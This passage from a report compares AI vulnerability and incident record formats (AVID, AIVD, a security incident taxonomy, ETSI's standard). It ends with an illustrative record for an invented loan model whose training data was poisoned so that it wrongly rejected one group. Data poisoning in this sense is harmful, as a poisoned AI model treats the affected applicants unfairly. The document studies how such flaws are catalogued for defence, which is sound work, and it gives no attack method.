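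Ambiguity can also be fixed. Cattell and colleagues note that CWE, CVSS and the standard product names became formal parts of the CVE system only in the mid-2000s, several years after CVE itself, and that CWE combined earlier lists by different groups. The vendor study suggests that shared definitions can help. Two researchers separately coded 100 passages from the policies and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, which is strong agreement. But they had discussed the codebook with each other, and sorting policy passages is probably easier than deciding when a flaw arose.

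AVID labeled the three DB-GPT flaws "Deployment". The descriptions made it fairly clear that the mistakes were in the code before the release, but AVID's editors had no rule about which moment to record, which suggests that ambiguity can matter more than missing information.

In a direct test, two groups of cataloguers would label the same flaws, say 50 of them. One group would see only the public records, and the other would also see the makers' internal documents. If cataloguers in the second group agreed with each other much more often, missing information would be the main obstacle. If both groups disagreed equally often, the labels would need revising first. The results would probably differ between labels, because documents about training can show when a flaw arose, but not how unfair a model has to be before "fairness" applies.

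### A proposed AI vulnerability database

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a database called AIVD, separate from AVID. Each record would have 15 "minimum elements", including an identifier, details of the model, the type of weakness, the root cause, the impact, a severity score, the affected products and the recommended remedies.

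None of the 15 elements is a lifecycle stage or a list of affected attributes. A contributor could describe both in prose under "root cause" and "impact", but readers could not search for them reliably.

The researchers' companion catalogue of weakness types, AI-CWE, does include a stage. Its sample entry, "Inadequate Input Filtering", gives "Inference" as the mode of introduction. The attacker acts at inference, when the model is in use, but the engineers presumably omitted the filter earlier, while building the system. The entry therefore records when the attack happens in a field meant for when the weakness was introduced.

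The researchers also fill in a complete record for a membership inference attack on machine-learning services from Google and Amazon. The root cause was that the services returned a full list of precise prediction scores, which gave attackers more information than a single answer would have. From this, a reader can infer that the fault lay in how the services presented their results and that it damaged privacy.

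The record names Facebook as the model's creator, apparently by mistake, since the affected products are Google's and Amazon's. It also gives a severity of 9.0 out of 10, although the researchers write that scoring AI vulnerabilities reliably requires further research. Reporters in a hurry would probably make more such errors.

New numbering authorities would assign the identifiers and determine the affected products. Fazelnia and colleagues suggest that contributors could take the weakness type, root cause, impact and remedy from an existing catalogue of AI attacks. That would save work, but such a catalogue, like CWE's phases, describes types of flaw rather than individual flaws.

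The most useful part of the proposal may be the AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a model. It would include the source of the training data, how people labelled it, any earlier model the maker adapted, and the software used. If someone discovered that a collection of photographs was poisoned, a company could search these lists for every model trained on it. The CVE format has no field linking a model to its training data. Makers would have to supply the lists, and some would refuse to name their training data for commercial or legal reasons. The researchers present the whole system as a proposal, and their record of the membership attack is a demonstration.

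### An AI security incident taxonomy

Bieringer and colleagues started their taxonomy in mid-2024 by asking twelve specialists for a "wish list" of what an incident report should contain. In their taxonomy, vulnerabilities and incidents have separate records that link to each other.

The incident record has a field for the lifecycle stage the model was in when the incident occurred, with choices from inception to retirement. Most incidents would probably fall in the later stages, because people were using the system at the time. The field therefore doesn't show when the flaw arose.

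Three fields in the vulnerability record come closer to that by describing where the model's data, parameters and code came from. One sample answer names a public data set to which the maker added 1,000 hand-labelled images. That is more informative than "training" because another company could check whether it uses the same data. But the fields describe everything that went into the model, not just the component that contained the flaw.

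The taxonomy classifies damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it treats a newly biased output as a loss of integrity. A separate field covers harm to people, such as financial loss or violated rights. A researcher looking for fairness problems would have to read that field and work out whether the model had caused the harm by treating groups differently.

The reporter would fill in most of the form, perhaps anonymously. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that some reporters won't know an incident's consequences, and suggest that a committee or a company's risk managers could assess them.

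Three of the researchers tested the form by each describing the same five incidents independently. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared labels by the number of different labels used. For example, two people who used seven different labels between them and shared five would score 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71, which was the average in the test. Agreement with ChatGPT's labels was lower, at around 0.55. These results are encouraging, but people who helped design a form are likely to agree about it more than strangers would. The researchers disagreed most about harm, the field closest to the affected attributes.

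### ETSI's incident records

Bieringer and colleagues write that ETSI adopted their taxonomy as the basis for a reporting standard, but elsewhere in the paper they write as if it had yet to be accepted. ETSI published two parts of its standard in March 2026, and neither includes the taxonomy in its numbered references. ETSI has also named a third part, on security, where the taxonomy would fit better.

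ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the general record. Its fields come mostly from a framework by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Only eight of the 30 fields are mandatory, and none of them records a lifecycle stage. Two optional fields record whether the incident is linked to the training data or to the model, and how. A reporter could use them to explain that someone had poisoned the data.

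Another optional field lists the principles an incident affected. It offers 14 choices, including fairness, privacy, robustness and safety, which are also on Pispa and Halunen's list. It omits accuracy, reliability and resiliency, but includes accountability, explainability and transparency, which Pispa and Halunen removed. ETSI doesn't ask for a measurement to support any choice.

Anyone who knows about an incident could submit a report, including governments, developers, users and people who suffered harm. Optional fields make sense for such a wide range of reporters, and most fields are optional, but the records will probably be uneven. The machine-readable version of the standard also needs some technical work before a database can use it, because it has placeholders instead of web addresses and lacks some necessary commas.

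The OECD's fields may still spread. NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft of an international standard that turns the same framework into a "minimally sufficient set of data elements" for incident reports.

Regulation could give providers a stronger reason to supply the facts. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, and investigate the cause. They may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, which suits flaws that take months to trace. But the reports go to authorities, not a public database, and providers may not have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited.

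*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls instead for flaw reports on general-purpose AI from people outside the companies that make it. ETSI reprints a table from the paper in an advisory annex. Outside reports could include flaws that have not yet caused an incident, but the reporters, like other outsiders, would often have to guess when a flaw arose.

### An illustrative record

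The record below is an example in a made-up format. It describes the invented loan model after someone poisoned its training data and all of its mistakes in group B became wrongful rejections. The bank has investigated the attack, but the outside researcher has only the bank's decisions on 100 applicants from each group.

| Field | The bank's entry | The outside researcher's entry |
|---|---|---|
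| Stage of introduction | Training | Unknown: no access to the training data |
| Stage of attack | Training only; no trigger needed | Unknown |
| Attacker's control | Chose the group, but not individual applicants | Unknown |
| Accuracy | Fell from 90% to 88% on 1,000 test applicants | Unknown: no repayment records |
| Fairness | Equalized odds difference rose from 0 to 24 points in the same test | Statistical parity difference of 16 points; no earlier figure |
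| Privacy | Not tested | Not tested |
| Evidence | Internal investigation | 50 approvals in group A and 34 in group B |

The researcher can compare approval rates, but can't calculate the equalized odds difference without knowing who would have repaid. The 16-point gap is also uncertain. Its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.135

So the true gap could plausibly be from about 2 to 30 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the researcher would need around 730 applicants from each group. Even then, the result could mislead if the applicants were not typical of their groups.

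Each "unknown" includes a reason where possible, because a blank field could mean that nobody looked, that nobody could find out, or that the bank refused to say. If the bank later confirmed that someone had poisoned the data, an editor could replace the researcher's first two entries without changing the fairness measurement.

Trend Micro counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025. If filling in the extra fields took another 30 minutes for each, numbering authorities would need about 1,065 more hours a year, not including testing. Measuring fairness would take far more work, and the bank might have to collect sensitive information about its applicants.

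Adding these labels has other drawbacks. A maker worried about lawsuits could enter "unknown" everywhere, and nobody outside could prove otherwise. Publishing details of a poisoned data source too early might help other attackers. Readers also couldn't rank models by fairness if one record used equalized odds and another used approval rates. Database operators could limit the initial work by adding only the two stage fields, which need no measurements.
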